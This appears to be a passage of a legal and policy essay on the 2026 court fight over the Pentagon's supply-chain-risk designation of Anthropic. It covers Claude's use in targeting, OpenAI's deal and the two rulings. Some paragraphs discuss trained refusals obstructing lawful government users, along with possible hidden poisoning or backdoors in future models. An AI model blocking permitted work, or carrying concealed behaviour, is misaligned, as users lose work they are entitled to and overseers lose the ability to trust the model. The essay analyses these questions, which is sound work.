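OpenAI relies more on what it calls its safety stack. It says its models run only in the cloud, that it operates and updates the filters itself, and that staff with security clearances are involved. If this is accurate, OpenAI kept much more technical control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon had objected to Anthropic because a vendor might interfere with a model during operations, so it is odd that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI, which would be better able to interfere.

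It is not publicly known what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. Altman told employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo, but OpenAI was a rival and had that day accepted the deal he had refused.

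The amendments followed a public protest. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of OpenAI helped to make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. Employees of both companies then filed a brief for Anthropic in the Washington case. Irpan (2026), one of these employees, stresses in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* that everyone signed in a personal capacity. The protest is consistent with the older surveys in which many AI workers accepted Pentagon funding, because the letter defended two particular limits and did not reject defence work. Tillipman attributes the change in OpenAI's contract to the backlash and not to any legal review.

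### Claude in military use during the dispute

The Pentagon kept using Claude while calling its maker, Anthropic, a threat. Tillipman cites Washington Post reports that Claude, working through Maven, was generating proposed targets in the campaign against Iran. Commanders reportedly depended on it so heavily that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it. The military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

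Using Claude to propose targets did not break Anthropic's rule against autonomous warfare if people did make the final decisions. The rule was narrower than much of the public argument implied, and it allowed Claude to be used very close to the act of killing. The protection a human decision gives depends on how much time the person has to make it. An officer reviewing 100 proposed targets in an hour, for example, would have 36 seconds for each.

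As far as the court record shows, Anthropic did not try to stop any operation. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another defence supplier, had questioned a use of Claude. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that the use was legal, moral or within Claude's abilities. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

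That April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and offered it for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports cited in the California order, the NSA and NASA were deploying it. The NSA, which OpenAI's deal excluded, is part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. The order gives no figures for how often Claude refused a military request or how many of the targets it proposed were wrong, which would be the best evidence of whether its safeguards affected operations.

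### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term without saying so publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and nobody there had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. She also pointed out that the punishment came on 27 February, a day after Amodei's public statement. The timing is weaker evidence than she suggests, because Hegseth had set that date as the deadline before Amodei made the statement. The government's own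 words are harder to reconcile with its argument. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's assessment said that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin also found that the designation did not fit the statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Congress passed it in 2010 to keep sabotaged equipment out of military systems, and it covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts, and a company that insists on a contract term is acting openly.

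The technical evidence hurt the Pentagon most. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic's witnesses explained why it could not:

1. The company hands over a finished model, which does not change by itself.
2. It cannot reach the model afterwards to alter it or shut it down, and it cannot see what the military types.
3. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model to replace the old one.
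4. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model and decide whether to install it.

The government offered no evidence against this and dropped the claim, arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version of Claude. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case rested only on its distrust of the company.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The law required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters mentioned none. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the risk assessment that the regulations assigned to the under secretary for intelligence.

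Lin thought other conduct by the government showed that it did not believe its own case. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is not conclusive, since a buyer can need a product and still distrust the company that makes it. Michael's email of 4 March is much stronger evidence, because he was trying to close a deal with Anthropic two days after calling it an "unacceptable national security threat".

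Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rejected its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order. Her ruling protects a supplier from punishment for defending a safeguard, but it does not require the Pentagon to accept the two limits, and Lin repeatedly noted that the department could choose another vendor.

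### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The second case concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, and went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

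At the hearing in May, two of the three judges focused mainly on the model. Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the rhetoric and the supposed kill switch, since the Pentagon would still have a model that was "unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

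On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Katsas. The table draws on the California order and on a law firm's summary of the second ruling, published by Mondaq:

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference the statute covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
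| Milder measures | No sign that the Pentagon considered any | The Pentagon had shown that none would do |
| Skipped procedures | Serious | Harmless |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation stands |

The courts differed first on the law, and both can be right. Congress wrote the later statute more broadly, and Katsas distinguished Lin's reading of the earlier one without rejecting it. The courts also disagreed about motive. Both motives could have been present, but the courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events about whether criticism had anything to do with the designation.

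Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to join the majority, so the summary almost certainly omits a "not". If so, her view would be that even the words "any person" do not cover a supplier that trains its product openly and states its terms.

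### Can training count as manipulation?

The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no access to Claude after delivery, a point that had badly hurt the Pentagon's case in California. But its main reasoning was that the way Anthropic trains Claude could still limit military operations. The statute does not require bad intentions. On the law firm's reading, ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can all count as "manipulation" if they risk denying or disrupting something the government needs the product to do.

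Good technical evidence supports part of this. A soldier cannot switch off a trained refusal. The disease agency's experience shows that a safeguard designed for the public can obstruct a legitimate government user. Testing helps, but the TrojAI programme found that it cannot prove a large language model is free of hidden behaviour.

All of this applies to every large AI model. OpenAI and Google also train theirs to refuse some requests. If training that might obstruct a lawful use makes a supplier a risk, the Pentagon could designate any of them, and the statute would do little to limit its choice. Anthropic differed in refusing to sign the "any lawful use" clause, but signing would not have changed Claude's parameters. The government itself told the California court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance, whatever the contract said.

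A defender of the ruling can answer that the clause still matters. A vendor that promises to support every lawful use has a reason to train its model to do so, because it breaks its contract if the model refuses. A vendor that rejects the clause has announced that it will put its own judgement first in some cases, and the buyer cannot tell from the weights exactly which ones. The government's lawyer made a similar point in May, when she spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". The vendor's rejection of the clause is therefore relevant evidence of how a future model might behave, but it does not make open training resemble tampering, which is what "manipulation" would ordinarily mean next to "sabotage".

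Under the majority's reasoning in the ruling, a supplier can be excluded from defence work because of safety controls that stay in its model's weights after delivery. A company that wants to avoid exclusion could train a more obedient model for the Pentagon.

### What is still undecided

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. He relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and appeals courts grant very few such requests.

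For now both rulings apply. The Pentagon can tell contractors to remove Claude from their work for it, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban. It had set 30 September as its deadline for ending all dealings with Anthropic. A shipbuilder whose contract includes the exclusion may not use Claude to design a destroyer, but may still be able to use it for payroll. Mondaq advises such firms to keep records showing that their use of Claude is separate from their Pentagon work.

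### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a weapon, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. People who admire Anthropic's two limits might object if a supplier refused to let its model help defend a particular ally. Such limits also create a practical problem, because a commander may use software that combines models from several vendors and cannot check each vendor's list of forbidden uses before acting. Writing for a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates when the military depends on a vendor.

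Anthropic's case starts from a company's freedom not to sell. A crane maker may refuse to certify its crane for a load it thinks will break it, and the customer's authority over the building site does not change how much the crane can lift. The comparison is persuasive for autonomous weapons, because Anthropic knows how Claude fails and the Pentagon has to find out by testing. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that he wanted a veto over its operations.

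The surveillance limit needs a different defence, since it rests on a view of what the law ought to be. If officials may lawfully read any public post and look up any one address, the law never had to forbid doing so for 200 million people, because no office has the staff. A model removes that obstacle, and "any lawful use" then permits something that no legislature has considered. The government is also the first to interpret what is lawful, and often nobody else does so until long after the event. But a gap in the law does not show that an AI company should fill it. Anthropic has the right to decline to take part, but it has no special authority on privacy.

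These positions conflict less than the two sides' language suggests, because each side can keep its principle if the Pentagon may buy elsewhere and Anthropic may refuse to sell. The Pentagon also has a fair reason to stop a product it has rejected from coming back in a subcontractor's software, although Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with that. Its argument from democracy does not justify forbidding the boot supplier to use Claude, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to do so.

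Tillipman thinks neither party should write these rules. Anthropic's limits bound only those who had signed them, and OpenAI's changed within days because of a public outcry. She wants Congress and the courts to settle what the military may do with AI. A statute would apply to every vendor's model, even if the vendor would agree to any terms.
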